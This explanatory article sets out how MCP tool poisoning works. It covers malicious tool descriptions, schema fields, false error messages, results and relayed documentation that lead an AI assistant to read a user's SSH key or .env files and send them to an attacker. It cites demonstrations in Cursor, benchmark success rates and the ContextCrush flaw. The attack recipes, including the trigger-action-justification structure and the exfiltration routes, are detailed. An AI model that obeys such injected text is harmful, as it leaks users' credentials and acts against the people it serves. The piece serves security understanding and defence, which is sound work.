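# How an untrusted MCP server can use tool descriptions to take files from a local system

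## How MCP puts a server's text in front of the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. Before then, developers usually wrote a separate connection for each service they wanted a language model to use, such as a database or a calendar. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) presents MCP as one shared contract that replaces those custom integrations. When the project that maintains the standard released the current version on 28 July 2026, it counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

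An MCP server describes each of its tools in ordinary sentences, which the model reads to learn what the tool does and when to use it. An attacker who writes a description can include instructions to the model, a technique security researchers call tool poisoning. These instructions can lead the model to open a private file on the user's computer that the attacker cannot reach, then pass its contents to the attacker.

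### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user works in, such as a code editor with an assistant or a desktop chat program. It connects to servers and runs the tool calls the model generates. The model takes in and produces only text, so it cannot open a file or reach a network except through the host.

A server is a program that offers tools to the host. A client is the part of the host that connects to one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates the clients, controls their permissions, and gathers output from all of them for the model.

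The host puts what it gathers into the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The model keeps no memory of the conversation between outputs, so each time the host must again supply its standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier calls.

An MCP server can run on the user's laptop or on a remote machine. In the local case, described in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and standard output, the text streams that an operating system gives every program. In the remote case, the server runs independently on someone else's machine, and the client sends each message to a web address as an HTTP request. Both cases use the same message format, JSON-RPC, a convention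 for asking another program to run a named function. In an example from Model Context Protocol's introductory guide, the editor Visual Studio Code can connect both to a filesystem server on the same machine and to a server that Sentry, an error-monitoring service, runs on its own platform.

An MCP server that uses HTTP can run on the user's own computer. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) advises that such servers accept connections only from that computer. Where a server runs matters more for security than the channel it uses. A local server usually runs under the user's account, with the user's permissions, so if it is malicious and nothing confines it, it can open the user's files itself without tricking a model. A remote server receives only the requests that clients send it, so its operator can get a file from the user's disk only if something on the user's side reads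 the file and sends it out.

### One ordinary exchange

Suppose that a user has connected an editor to a calculator server and wants the sum of 1,249 and 387.

The client sends the server a request named `tools/list`. Older versions of the protocol required a handshake before this request. The July 2026 version dropped the handshake, and each request now carries the details it needs. In both the older and current versions, the server sends the description text in its reply to `tools/list`.

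The server replies with a list of its tools. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page includes almost exactly this calculator as an example. The tool has a name, `calculate_sum`; a description, "Add two numbers"; and an input schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts, here two required numbers called `a` and `b`. A schema can also contain sentences. On the same page, a weather tool's schema includes a note that the location should be a city name or zip code.

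The host now places these definitions in the model's context. In MCP's outline for developers, the application fetches the tools of every connected server and merges them into one registry for the model. MCP does not dictate how an application manages context after that, so a host can load every definition at the start or hold some back until they look relevant. It can also cache a tool list, because replies now include how long they stay fresh. Under a draft on the official MCP site, servers should return their tools in the same order each time, partly to help this caching work well.

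On present evidence, the host rarely alters the text. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined twelve frameworks, most of them software libraries for building AI agents, and reported that frameworks insert the description into the model's context word for word. Their audit covers frameworks, and finished products such as commercial editors may add their own checks.

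With the tool's definition and the user's question in its context, the model can either answer directly or produce a structured request that names `calculate_sum` and gives 1249 and 387 as the arguments. The specification's term for this is "model-controlled", which means that the model can select and invoke tools based on the conversation, although the maintainers advise that a person should always be able to refuse a call. The host finds the tool's server, and the client sends that server a `tools/call` request containing the tool's name and the two numbers. The server adds the numbers and returns "1636" as text. The host adds this result to the context, and the model uses it to write its answer.

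The calculator's operator has learned only two numbers, as the protocol's designers intended. Under the Model Context Protocol's architectural principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host keeps the full history. The designers set no comparable limit on what a server can add to the conversation. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that the description field is free natural-language text with no maximum length, content restrictions or machine-readable security label.

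The host must put a tool's description in the context before the model can decide whether to use the tool, so the model reads the description before anyone has called the tool, and perhaps in a session where nobody ever does. A user who connects the calculator and then spends the afternoon fixing a web page may have the calculator's description in the context the whole time. A dubious tool can therefore do harm without ever running. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Jumping the line* (2025), called this problem "line jumping" because a malicious server can carry out an attack before the host has invoked any of its tools.

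### Why the model cannot reliably separate documentation from orders

Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions reach a model through material it processes rather than from its user. In a familiar example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, but somebody has written a sentence on the page telling AI systems to do something else, and the assistant does it. Shaikh and Montaruli credit Greshake and colleagues with formalising the attack. Greshake and colleagues showed that text an application retrieves from outside can override the application's instructions to the model.

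The weakness arises because software gives a language model its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Markers can show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some of these sources more weight than others. This weighting is a learned tendency, which no separate mechanism enforces. Databases once had a similar weakness, and attackers could get them to run commands typed into web forms. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no separate channel for data, so anything it reads can affect what it writes next, including which tool it calls.

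Malicious instructions are harder for a model to recognize in a tool description than on a web page. A model can learn to be suspicious of orders for an AI assistant on a page about gardening, since they have no reason to be there, but a tool description is supposed to direct the model. The Model Context Protocol defines the description field as an explanation of what the tool does and when to use it, and telling a model when to use a tool is already a direction. The protocol also recommends that servers that store data between calls, such as a shopping cart, state in the description how long the data will last, so that the model can see this when it decides whether to create a cart.

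Honest developers also use tool descriptions to give the model instructions. They might tell it to list the tables with another tool before it runs a database query, or to ask the user for a currency before it uses a payments tool. The user would want the model to follow both instructions. An attacker can write instructions in the same form and put them in the same field. The model has to judge whether the extra step serves the user's task, partly from an explanation the attacker wrote.

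The model also cannot rely on knowing where the text came from. A server can state its own name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify these details and that developers should not rely on them for security decisions. A stranger's server can therefore use the name of a well-known company. Even if the name is accurate, the model cannot work out from the context whether the people behind the server are honest.

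tianpan.co's *Your Tool Descriptions Are an Instruction Channel the Model Obeys* (2026), a post on a personal blog, calls a tool description an instruction that the model treats as authoritative. This is a fair account of the field's purpose, but models do not always obey. Shaikh and Montaruli found large differences between models and recorded refusals in which a model cited the poisoned description as its reason. They also recorded one model that identified the text as a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway. Recognising an attack evidently does not ensure that a model will refuse it, and users cannot count on a model to do either.

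### The calculator and the key

Suppose a programmer works in a code editor with an AI assistant. The editor is the host, and the assistant has a tool for reading files. The editor runs under the programmer's account and, unlike some editors, doesn't confine the assistant to the current project's folder, so the tool can open anything in the programmer's home directory.

The programmer has also connected the editor to a remote calculator server run by a stranger. Its one tool correctly adds two numbers. The programmer cannot inspect the server's code, because the code is on the stranger's machine. The editor receives only the text of the tool definition and the replies to calls.

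The home directory contains a private SSH key. Programmers usually use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to other computers over a network, and many also use it to upload code to hosting services such as GitHub. SSH uses a pair of keys: the programmer puts the public key on each machine or service, and the private key stays in a small file on the programmer's own computer. Anyone with a copy of that file can log in as the programmer wherever the public key is in place, unless a passphrase protects the file or the other machine requires further proof of identity. Copying the private key leaves the original where it was, so nothing appears to be missing. The copy works until someone removes the public key from every machine that accepts it.

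The stranger wants the key and controls only what the calculator server sends: the tool's description, the rest of its definition, and its replies to calls. The stranger can also read the arguments in each `tools/call` request that the client sends to the stranger's machine. The stranger cannot change the model, the editor or its system prompt, cannot write or edit the programmer's messages, and has no other program on the programmer's computer. The attack does not depend on a bug in the editor's code.

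Shaikh and Montaruli use nearly the same threat model. Their attacker controls one or more malicious servers in the victim's configuration but cannot touch the system prompt, the user's messages, the framework's code or the model's weights. They concentrate on exfiltration, which means sending data without authorisation to a place the attacker can read, because a test server can independently record whether the data arrived. They ran their servers locally, over standard input and output, to make the tests repeatable. A `tools/list` reply has the same fields over HTTP, so their results should be relevant to a remote calculator too, though they did not test whether the connection type matters.

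The attack depends most on the assumption that the programmer has connected the server. Shaikh and Montaruli argue that an attacker can easily meet this condition by publishing a server and waiting. People find servers as software packages and registry entries, and can also pick them up from configuration files that colleagues share. Shaikh and Montaruli also cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers, 40.55% of which had no authentication. This is better evidence of how loosely people run remote servers than of how many are malicious, because a missing login lets strangers use a server but doesn't show whether its operator means harm. Ordinary behaviour supports the assumption better, since a calculator looks harmless and a programmer who wants one has little reason to ask who runs it.

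## How a tool description leads a model to read a local file and send it out

### From the description to the stolen key

The attacker who runs the calculator server edits the tool's definition but keeps the accurate description, "Add two numbers", because the model uses it to decide when to call the tool. The attacker adds a third parameter to the input schema, a text field with an unremarkable name, because the two existing fields accept only numbers. The attacker then adds an instruction to the description to read the programmer's private SSH key before each use of the tool and put its contents in the new field, along with a reason, such as that the tool fails otherwise.

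When the editor next fetches the tool list, the host places this definition in the model's context. The key is still safe at this point. Later, the programmer asks for the sum of 1,249 and 387. This harmless request gives the model a reason to use the calculator.

The model now has to work out what a call to the calculator requires. *TRUSTDESC* (2026), a paper on a defence against tool poisoning, points out that a model cannot see a tool's code and relies entirely on the description when it selects a tool. The model therefore cannot check whether the calculator would work without the key. According to *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), in a successful attack the model takes the malicious instruction as a constraint its plan must satisfy to fulfil the user's request. On this account, the model finds no conflict between the programmer's request and the stranger's instruction,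 because it treats reading the key as part of doing the sum. Shaikh and Montaruli found their transcripts consistent with this account, but did not check it against any model's internals.

The model then calls the editor's own file-reading tool, passing the key's location as the argument. The stranger can supply that location without having seen the machine because SSH programs keep keys in a standard folder under standard names. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a malicious component does not need its own file or email access if it can get the shared model to use trusted tools that have it. The editor opens the file and returns the text to the model as a tool result.

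The key is now in the context. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the key has already left the programmer's computer, but the stranger still cannot read it. Sending it to the stranger takes a second tool call. The model generates a request for `calculate_sum` with 1249, 387 and, in the third field, a copy of the key. A private key is usually a few hundred to a few thousand characters long, so a model can copy it in full. The client sends the request to the stranger's server, as it should for any call to that server's tool. The server stores the key, adds the numbers and returns "1636", and the model gives the programmer the right answer.

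A correct answer helps conceal the theft, because the programmer might investigate a broken calculator. Liu and colleagues ran 32 test cases five times each on eight models, inside isolated containers. They then checked for physical traces of the attack, such as new files and server logs, and recorded whether the model had completed the user's request. Average completion of that request ranged from about 92% to nearly 100% across the models, which shows that an attacker does not have to disrupt the user's work. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the attack and the user's task each succeeded in more than 99% of runs, so the two must have succeeded together almost every time. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

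The attack can fail at any step. The model may ignore or refuse the instruction, the host may confine the file tool to one folder, or the programmer may decline one of the calls. The model may also read the key but leave it out of the second call, so the stranger doesn't receive it.

### Invariant Labs' demonstration in Cursor

The calculator example follows an attack that Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, an AI agent security company, published on 1 April 2025. Their *MCP Security Notification* introduced the term "tool poisoning" and demonstrated the attack in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Their server offered one tool, which took two numbers and a text parameter called `sidenote`.

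The tool's description began with an accurate sentence about addition, followed by a block of text marked as important. The block told the model to read two files before using the tool and pass their contents as the `sidenote`, with a warning that the tool would not work otherwise. It also told the model not to mention the files, on the grounds that doing so might upset the user, and to explain the mathematics of addition in detail.

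Cursor's agent read the user's private SSH key and Cursor's MCP settings file, then sent the contents of both to the server. The settings file often contains credentials for other servers the user has connected, so an attacker who obtains it may be able to get into services unrelated to the addition tool. The user saw an ordinary request to add two numbers. Cursor asked for confirmation before running the tool, but its dialog did not show the key.

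In the code that Invariant Labs published, the function behind the tool ignores the `sidenote` parameter and returns the sum. It needs no code to steal files, because their contents reach the server as part of the call. A reviewer who read only the executable code would see an addition function with an unused parameter.

The software developer Simon Willison published a variant in which the function first forwards the `sidenote` to an outside web address and then returns the correct sum. The forwarding matters when the server runs on the user's own machine, because without it the file contents would only move from one local program to another. But an unconfined local server could open the files itself, so the attacker gains most from tool poisoning when the server is remote or when some restriction prevents it from reading the user's files.

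Invariant Labs showed that the attack could work in one product but gave no success rate, and both the products and the models have changed since. In November 2025, seven months after that demonstration, Huang, Huang and colleagues tried a nearly identical addition tool on seven applications (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). They replaced the SSH key with a dummy text file and asked for the sum of 12 and 12. Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue refused to read the files, and Cline also warned the user about possible data theft. The researchers rated Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow "partial", meaning the attack ran but met warnings or limits. Cursor read both files and passed on their contents without a warning.

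Huang and colleagues credit the three refusals to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Code ran the same model and did worse, so something in the application around the model probably matters too. Cursor ran on its default selection of models, so it is impossible to tell how much of its failure was due to the editor. The ratings are for versions that are now almost a year old, so they are better evidence that the attack still worked after it was published than of how any of these products behaves today.

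### What makes a description effective

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, turned the demonstration into a benchmark. They took the real tool lists of 45 MCP servers, added poisoned tools, gave models harmless requests and recorded the calls the models generated. The attack succeeded in up to 72.8% of valid runs, depending on the model. From this work they concluded that an effective poisoned description has three components:

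- **Trigger condition:** the circumstance in which the model should act. In the Cursor demonstration, this was any use of the addition tool.
- **Malicious action:** the thing the attacker wants done, such as reading a file and passing on its contents.
- **Plausible justification:** a reason why the action is necessary. In Cursor, the reason was that the tool would otherwise not work.

A tool description can give an implausible reason for needing local files. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a tool that tells the time supposedly needs the user's SSH key for accurate synchronisation. Liu and colleagues describe a weather tool that supposedly has to list the files on the desktop to keep its data current. Neither tool would need this access, but real tools do sometimes need a configuration file or a credential before they will run.

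The trigger condition appears to matter because of where a description sits in the context. Wang and colleagues took malicious texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark for instructions hidden in tool results, moved them into tool descriptions, and tested them on Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model. With the model's reasoning mode on, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the descriptions written for MCPTox. With it off, the rates were 0% and 14%.

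They attribute this to the InjecAgent texts containing only a malicious action. When the model reads a tool's result, that result is the newest text in the context and the model is about to respond to it, so a bare command can be enough. A tool description has been in the context since the host loaded the tools, along with many other descriptions. A bare command there has no connection to what the user has just asked for, and the model largely ignores it. A trigger condition supplies that connection, because the user's request makes the instruction relevant.

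Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their experiment tests it only loosely because they used one small model and the two sets of texts differed in more than the trigger. A stricter test would remove one component at a time from a single successful description.

Shaikh and Montaruli's tests in July 2026 also suggest that the three components help but are not necessary. The simplest description they list as effective marks an instruction as important, tells the model to read a file first and send its contents to a web address, and gives no reason. Their most successful descriptions were more elaborate, naming a legitimate tool, specifying where the data should go and giving a justification such as compliance logging. Both teams' lists include justification. The named tool and the destination matter more in Shaikh and Montaruli's work because they checked whether data arrived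 somewhere, whereas Wang and colleagues examined only the calls a model generated.

Forceful wording seems to add little. When Wang and colleagues began their instructions with stock attack phrases, such as an order to ignore everything earlier, the average success rate rose by only 2.0% to 2.6%. Most of the success came from descriptions that read like a tool's ordinary requirements.

### Three patterns, two of which never need the poisoned tool

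Wang and colleagues sort the attacks by what sets them off and what they change.

In the explicit-trigger pattern, the attacker offers a tool that the user will want, such as one that gives the current time. The attacker writes in its description that the model must read the SSH key to use the tool. When the user asks for the time, the request matches the tool's stated purpose, so the model consults the description containing this instruction. The calculator and the Cursor demonstration use the same kind of trigger.

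With an implicit trigger, the user asks for something unrelated to the poisoned tool. The attacker presents the tool as a system function, such as a security check, and writes in its description that the model must read the SSH key before any file operation to verify the user's permissions. When the user asks for a new file in a project folder, the model reads the key with the ordinary file-reading tool and then creates the file. The model doesn't need to call the poisoned tool, because it treats the tool's description as a rule for using other tools.

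Parameter tampering also relies on an implicit trigger, but it alters a call that the user wanted. For example, the user asks the assistant to email John about tomorrow's meeting. The description of an unrelated tool contains a rule that all email must go to a certain address for secure routing, so the model calls the genuine email tool and enters the attacker's address as the recipient. This pattern was the most successful of the three on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have trouble noticing it because the user asked for the call and only one value in it is wrong. Invariant Labs had already used the technique in a second Cursor experiment with an email tool.

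In the implicit-trigger and tampering attacks, the model does not need to call the poisoned tool, so a user who reviews the record of tool calls may find only tools they trust. A host that checks only for calls to unfamiliar tools would not detect these attacks.

MCPTox applies this idea even to explicit triggers. Wang and colleagues count a run as a success only when a legitimate tool carries out the harmful action. If the model calls the poisoned tool itself, they record a failure, because the call would be easier to notice. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures they analysed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is highly risky. Their benchmark therefore does not measure the full attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, in which the poisoned tool collects the stolen file.

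The benchmark also counts some attacks as successful when they don't amount to exfiltration. In the printed examples of the time tool and the security check, the harmful action is reading the SSH key. Wang and colleagues describe this as leading to exfiltration, but a file that the model has only read is in its context and has not yet reached the attacker. Tampering with an email does send the attacker data, but only the message the user was already sending.

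An attacker can also set the trigger to fire when the context contains something worth taking. In Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), a poisoned description directs the model to forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The attacker could instead choose a pattern in the data, such as the format of an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. Such an attack does not have to open a file, because the context already includes anything the user has pasted in and any file the assistant opened earlier for a good reason. Data held by other connected services is also exposed. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), an untrusted server extracted data from an agent that was also connected to a trusted WhatsApp server.

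### How the data leaves

The attacker, who runs the calculator server, receives the key as an argument to the calculator tool. This works only if the tool has a field that accepts text and the model calls the tool. The attacker doesn't need an email account or web-request tool on the user's side, because the user has already connected to the attacker's server.

The user does not have to ask for the attacker's tool, either. Huang and colleagues tested a logging tool whose description labeled it highest priority and included an instruction to run it before any tool on another server. Its fields were for the name of the tool the model was about to use and the user prompt that had led to it. In November 2025 Cursor's agent called the logging tool automatically, and the tool recorded the user's activity. Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code did not run it automatically. The test server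 wrote its log to a local file, but a remote server would have received the same details directly.

Data can also leave through a legitimate tool that sends messages or makes web requests. The model puts the stolen text in the body of the message or request and addresses it to the attacker. This works only if the user has connected such a tool and the tool accepts a destination the attacker chose. With this method, the attacker's own tool does not appear in the record of calls.

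In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, data could leave by either route. They gave each model a malicious server and a legitimate one with three tools for files and two for web requests. They planted a secret in the shared folder and set up a separate web server, standing in for the attacker's, to record anything sent to it. Only the legitimate web-request tools could reach this recording server. In 742 of the 2,113 runs they counted as vulnerable, a request reached it, and in 255 of those 742 runs the request carried the secret.

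In another 1,067 vulnerable runs, the model put the attacker's web address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. These tools, which had names such as `send_data`, only logged the call and returned a canned reply, so nothing reached the recording server. In a real attack, the call would have given the attacker whatever it contained. A defender who monitored only the web-request tools would have missed all 1,067 calls. But the address alone does not prove that the call also contained the secret, so these runs are weaker evidence of theft than the 255. In a further 290 runs, the model read the planted file but no network traffic followed.

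Some tools can leak data even though they seem unable to reach an outsider. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, from a security blog, examines a server that Anthropic published for the workplace chat service Slack and no longer maintains. Even if an agent can post only to a private channel that the attacker cannot read, Slack visits links in its messages to prepare previews. If the model has put stolen text in a link's address, that visit sends the text to whoever runs the website. The demonstration began with instructions from untrusted data rather than a tool description, but Slack would fetch the link either way.

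## Instructions in returned data and in other fields

The attacks above rely on a tool's description, but a server also supplies the name and description of each parameter, the result of every call, and error messages. It can also offer files and other data for the host to load. All of this can enter the model's context, and an attacker can put instructions in any of it.

Shaikh and Montaruli match each kind of text to the stage at which the model is likely to act on it: the description during planning, when the model decides which tools to use; the input schema when it fills in a call's arguments; and the result when it decides what to do next. *MCP Security Bench*, a set of test attacks on MCP agents, uses much the same stages (*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025)). The model has both the schema and the description from the start, because they arrive in the same `tools/list` reply, but it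 has little use for a parameter's details until it needs a value for that parameter.

### Parameter names and other schema text

The model chooses a tool before it fills in the arguments. An attacker who writes in the schema may therefore only need to label a field as the place for a private file's contents, and doesn't have to argue that adding two numbers requires the file.

The first demonstrations came from the security firm CyberArk in May 2025. In *Poison everywhere*, Kosman (2025) altered the code that generates tool definitions in MCP's Python software kit. Each test put an instruction in a different part of an addition tool's schema to see how Cursor would respond. An instruction in a parameter's type failed because Cursor checks types and rejected the tool. When the instruction was in the list of required parameters, the model tried to follow it, but Cursor refused the call because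 it contained an unknown parameter.

The other two attempts succeeded. In one, Kosman added a non-standard field to the schema, and the model followed the instruction inside it. In the other, the description gave only the tool's real purpose. The only malicious text was the name of the third parameter, which referred to the contents of the user's SSH key, and the model inferred from that name what to supply.

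Cursor stopped the first two attempts by checking the form of the definition or the call. This kind of check can't stop the last attempt, because the parameter name was valid. Kosman also points out that MCP doesn't require clients to check types as strictly as Cursor did.

Kosman reported a single outcome for each test, so these results show that attacks through schema text can work but not how often. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that the models they tested in July 2026 tend not to treat text found only in the schema as an instruction. They break down their results by type of attack but give no separate figure for schema text. The most successful type, which they call parameter binding, had a success rate of 51.9%, so models can still be attacked when they fill in arguments.

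The results were clearer for annotations, which are optional properties that describe how a tool behaves. Attacks through annotations succeeded in 24.3% of valid runs, close to the 27.2% for ordinary tool poisoning. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### An error message that requests a file

Now suppose the calculator's definition contains nothing suspicious. It has an accurate description, two number fields and an optional text field for a note. The programmer asks for the sum of 1,249 and 387, and the model calls the tool with those numbers.

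The server replies with an error instead of the sum. According to the error, the calculation cannot continue until the caller supplies the contents of the private SSH key in the note field. The client passes this message to the model, which may treat supplying the key as a step in the task. If it does, it opens the key with the editor's file-reading tool and calls the calculator again with the key in the note. The server keeps the key and returns "1636".

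Kosman described this sequence for an addition tool with a clean description and called it an "advanced tool poisoning attack". The programmer gets the right answer after one failed attempt, and a single failure is not unusual for an AI agent.

The error looks normal because MCP's designers want models to use error messages to correct their calls. The specification distinguishes protocol errors, such as a request for a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. Clients may pass protocol errors to the model, but they *should* pass on tool execution errors so that the model can correct itself and try again. In the specification's example, a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past and supplies today's date. The model is meant to change the date and repeat the call.

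The calculator's false error has the same form, since it describes a problem with the arguments and how to fix it. A host could block it by withholding all execution errors from the model, but the model could not then recover from ordinary mistakes. The attacker could also put the same request in a successful result.

The content of the request does reveal the attack, because a calculator has no use for an SSH key. Kosman recommends training or prompting models to notice such mismatches, and monitoring for unexpected tool calls immediately after an error. The specification also defines a proper way for servers to ask for missing information. A server can return a result marked `input_required` with a request for information such as the user's GitHub username, and the client sends the answer when it repeats the call. Because an honest server can use this method, a demand for a private file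 inside an error message is more suspicious, but nothing prevents a server from making one.

### Results that report success

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes an attack in which no error occurs. The researchers built a server with a harmless documentation tool and a tool for sending feedback. When a model sent feedback, the server returned a convincing receipt with an identification number and the time, followed by a request, presented as company policy, for another call containing the contents of any `.env` files. These files store a project's settings, which often include database passwords and API keys. The researchers reported that multiple commercial AI agents complied. As the InjecAgent comparison suggested, an instruction in a result may need less justification than one in a description.

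Results can also contain images and audio. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) tested an email workflow in which an image attachment contained a destination the attacker had chosen. In all five baseline runs, the agent sent a Microsoft Teams message to that destination. After they gave the server stricter controls, such as a list of permitted destinations, the agent still processed the image and sent the message, but never to the attacker's channel.

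The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs and advises clients to validate results before passing them to the model. A malicious server will ignore the requirement. A client can check results against any structure the tool declares, but text that matches that structure can still contain a malicious instruction.

### Resources

A resource is data that a server offers to the host, such as a file or the layout of a database. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes resources as "application-driven", meaning the host decides how they enter the context. According to Model Context Protocol's *Resources*, a draft version of the specification, the user might select a resource from a list or search for one, or the host might include it automatically, based on its own rules or the model's choice.

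When a malicious resource takes effect therefore depends on the host. If the host includes resources automatically, malicious text can reach the model without anyone selecting it. If the host relies on the user to choose, the text does nothing until the user selects it. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) places the attack at this point in an agent's workflow. The model then has good reason to consider the text relevant, because the user picked it. The same paper describes a similar attack through prompts, the ready-made requests that a server can offer to users. The server can add its own instructions to a prompt that the user has chosen for another purpose.

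Resources have probably been a less common route than tools. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) noted in *MCPXKIT* that some clients, including Cursor, did not support them at the time. But a tool result can include a resource or a link to one. The specification does not guarantee that a linked resource will appear in the server's resource list, so a person who has checked that list may not have seen everything the server can supply.

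### How a result differs from a description

A tool description can take effect before any tool is called. It also lasts longer than a tool result, because the host can load it again in every new conversation while the server is connected. But the attacker has to write it before knowing what the user will ask for, and anyone who fetches the tool list can inspect it.

A tool's result reaches the model only after a call. It then stays in that conversation's history but doesn't normally carry over to the next one. Results give the attacker more flexibility than descriptions, because the server receives the call's arguments before it replies and can fit the reply to them. The server can also return correct answers most of the time and a malicious error only in certain circumstances. Kosman warns that a developer who tries such a tool may therefore see nothing wrong, and that an agent making thousands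 of calls a minute produces too many results for a person to read. Reviewers and scanners that check only the tool's description will also miss the attack.

Under the specification, a server's tool list must not vary between connections or change as a side effect of other requests, although it may depend on the caller's permissions. A malicious server can break this rule, but a client that compares two copies of the list may notice. Tool results naturally vary from call to call, so the client has no fixed copy to compare them with.

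It is not clear whether malicious instructions succeed more often in returned data or in tool descriptions. Guo and colleagues tried each of their attacks ten times. An attack in which a weather tool returned a false error telling the model to verify its identity with another tool succeeded nine times. Descriptions that told the model to retrieve files succeeded ten times. A difference of one run in ten is too small to show which route works better, and calling another tool because of a false error is a less serious failure than giving away a file.

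Hao and Tan did far more runs, about 860 for each kind of attack, on four older OpenAI models. Poisoned descriptions and schemas succeeded in 22.6% of runs, and malicious servers succeeded in 34.5%. The malicious servers included some that performed harmful actions themselves as well as some that returned malicious text, so the difference can't be attributed to returned text alone.

### Malicious servers and honest servers that relay a stranger's text

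The calculator's operator is the attacker, but an honest server can do the same damage if it passes on text that someone else wrote. Many useful servers are built to do this, such as those that fetch web pages, read email or look up documentation.

Kosman's second demonstration used a weather tool. The tool's description was accurate, and its code sent a date to an outside weather service and returned the reply to the model unchanged. The attacker controlled only the weather service. When the service received only a date, it returned an error requiring the request to include the contents of the user's SSH key as well. The model read the key with a file tool on another server and repeated the request with the key after the date. The weather tool forwarded both to the service, which answered with a temperature. Reviewing the tool's code would not have revealed the malicious instruction, because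 it was only in the service's reply.

An attacker who only writes text that an honest server returns has less control than one who runs a malicious server. Unlike the calculator's operator, someone who poisons a web page doesn't receive the data directly, so the attack also needs a way to send it out. The weather tool provided one by forwarding its argument to the attacker.

The two cases also call for different precautions. A user can avoid a malicious server by finding out who runs it, or disconnect it once its purpose becomes clear. Finding out who runs an honest server does little good if the operator has not checked the text that passes through the server. The rule that servers must sanitise their outputs is more useful here, because an honest operator will at least try to follow it.

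### ContextCrush

In February 2026, researchers at Noma Labs, part of the security company Noma Security, disclosed a flaw of this kind in Context7, an MCP server operated by the software company Upstash. They named the flaw ContextCrush. Context7 gives coding assistants such as Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf current documentation for software libraries. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it had around 50,000 stars on GitHub and more than 8 million downloads.

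The flaw was in a feature called Custom Rules, which let a library's maintainers add instructions to help AI assistants interpret its documentation. Context7 delivered these rules exactly as written. An attacker could register a library with a GitHub account, write malicious rules for it, and wait for a developer's assistant to look it up. The assistant would then receive the rules through a server the developer had good reason to trust. The attacker didn't need to run an MCP server or have any contact with the developer's computer.

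In the researchers' demonstration, an assistant following the rules searched for `.env` files and sent their contents to an online code repository that the attacker controlled. It then deleted local files on the pretext of cleaning up. It did all this with the access it already had on the developer's machine. The researchers also warned that attackers can manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores, so a malicious library might look well established.

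Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February. Upstash began work on it the next day and on 23 February released a fix that sanitised the rules and added other safeguards. The rules are hard to sanitise because the feature exists to give instructions to models, so a filter has to separate helpful instructions from harmful ones. Infosecurity Magazine reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

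The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published a record of the flaw on 18 August, which lists Context7 up to version 2.1.2 as affected (NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026)). Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it 6.4 out of 10, or medium. The score's breakdown lists no harm to Context7 itself, only to the systems connected to it.

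## How one server's text can use another server's permissions

In most of the attacks so far, the person who wrote the malicious text could not open the user's files, and the assistant opened them instead. MCP's designers separated servers, so one server cannot message another or use its login. But one model reads the text from all of them and can call all their tools.

### What separates the servers, and where they meet

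A diagram on the Model Context Protocol's architecture page shows one host with three clients, each connected to its own server. Two of the servers run on the user's machine, one for files and code and one for a database, and the third is on the internet. The servers are not connected to each other, and the protocol has no message that the internet server's operator could use to request a document on the user's disk from the file server.

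Logins are separate too. After a user signs in to a remote server, the client usually includes an access token, a string that represents the user's permission, in its requests. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids a server to accept tokens that were not issued for it. If the programmer signs in to both the calculator and an email server, the calculator's operator can keep the token the editor sends to the calculator, but an email server that follows this rule will reject it.

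The separation between servers ends at the host. According to the architecture page, the host is responsible for both enforcing security boundaries and collecting context from all its clients. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, traced how Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop handle context from their clients. Each host starts a separate process for each client but sends the model a single list of tools, which combines those from every server with the host's own built-in tools.

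The model then decides what each server receives. Under MCP's design principles, a server should get only the contextual information it needs, but the model judges that need from the server's own description. This is how the calculator can obtain the SSH key.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, attribute the problem to the specification itself. The December 2024 version they studied defined no isolation between servers, and they point out that the context mixes the servers' outputs without tracking where each came from. The current architecture page gives the host control over interactions between servers but doesn't explain how a host should stop one server's text from affecting the use of another server's tools.

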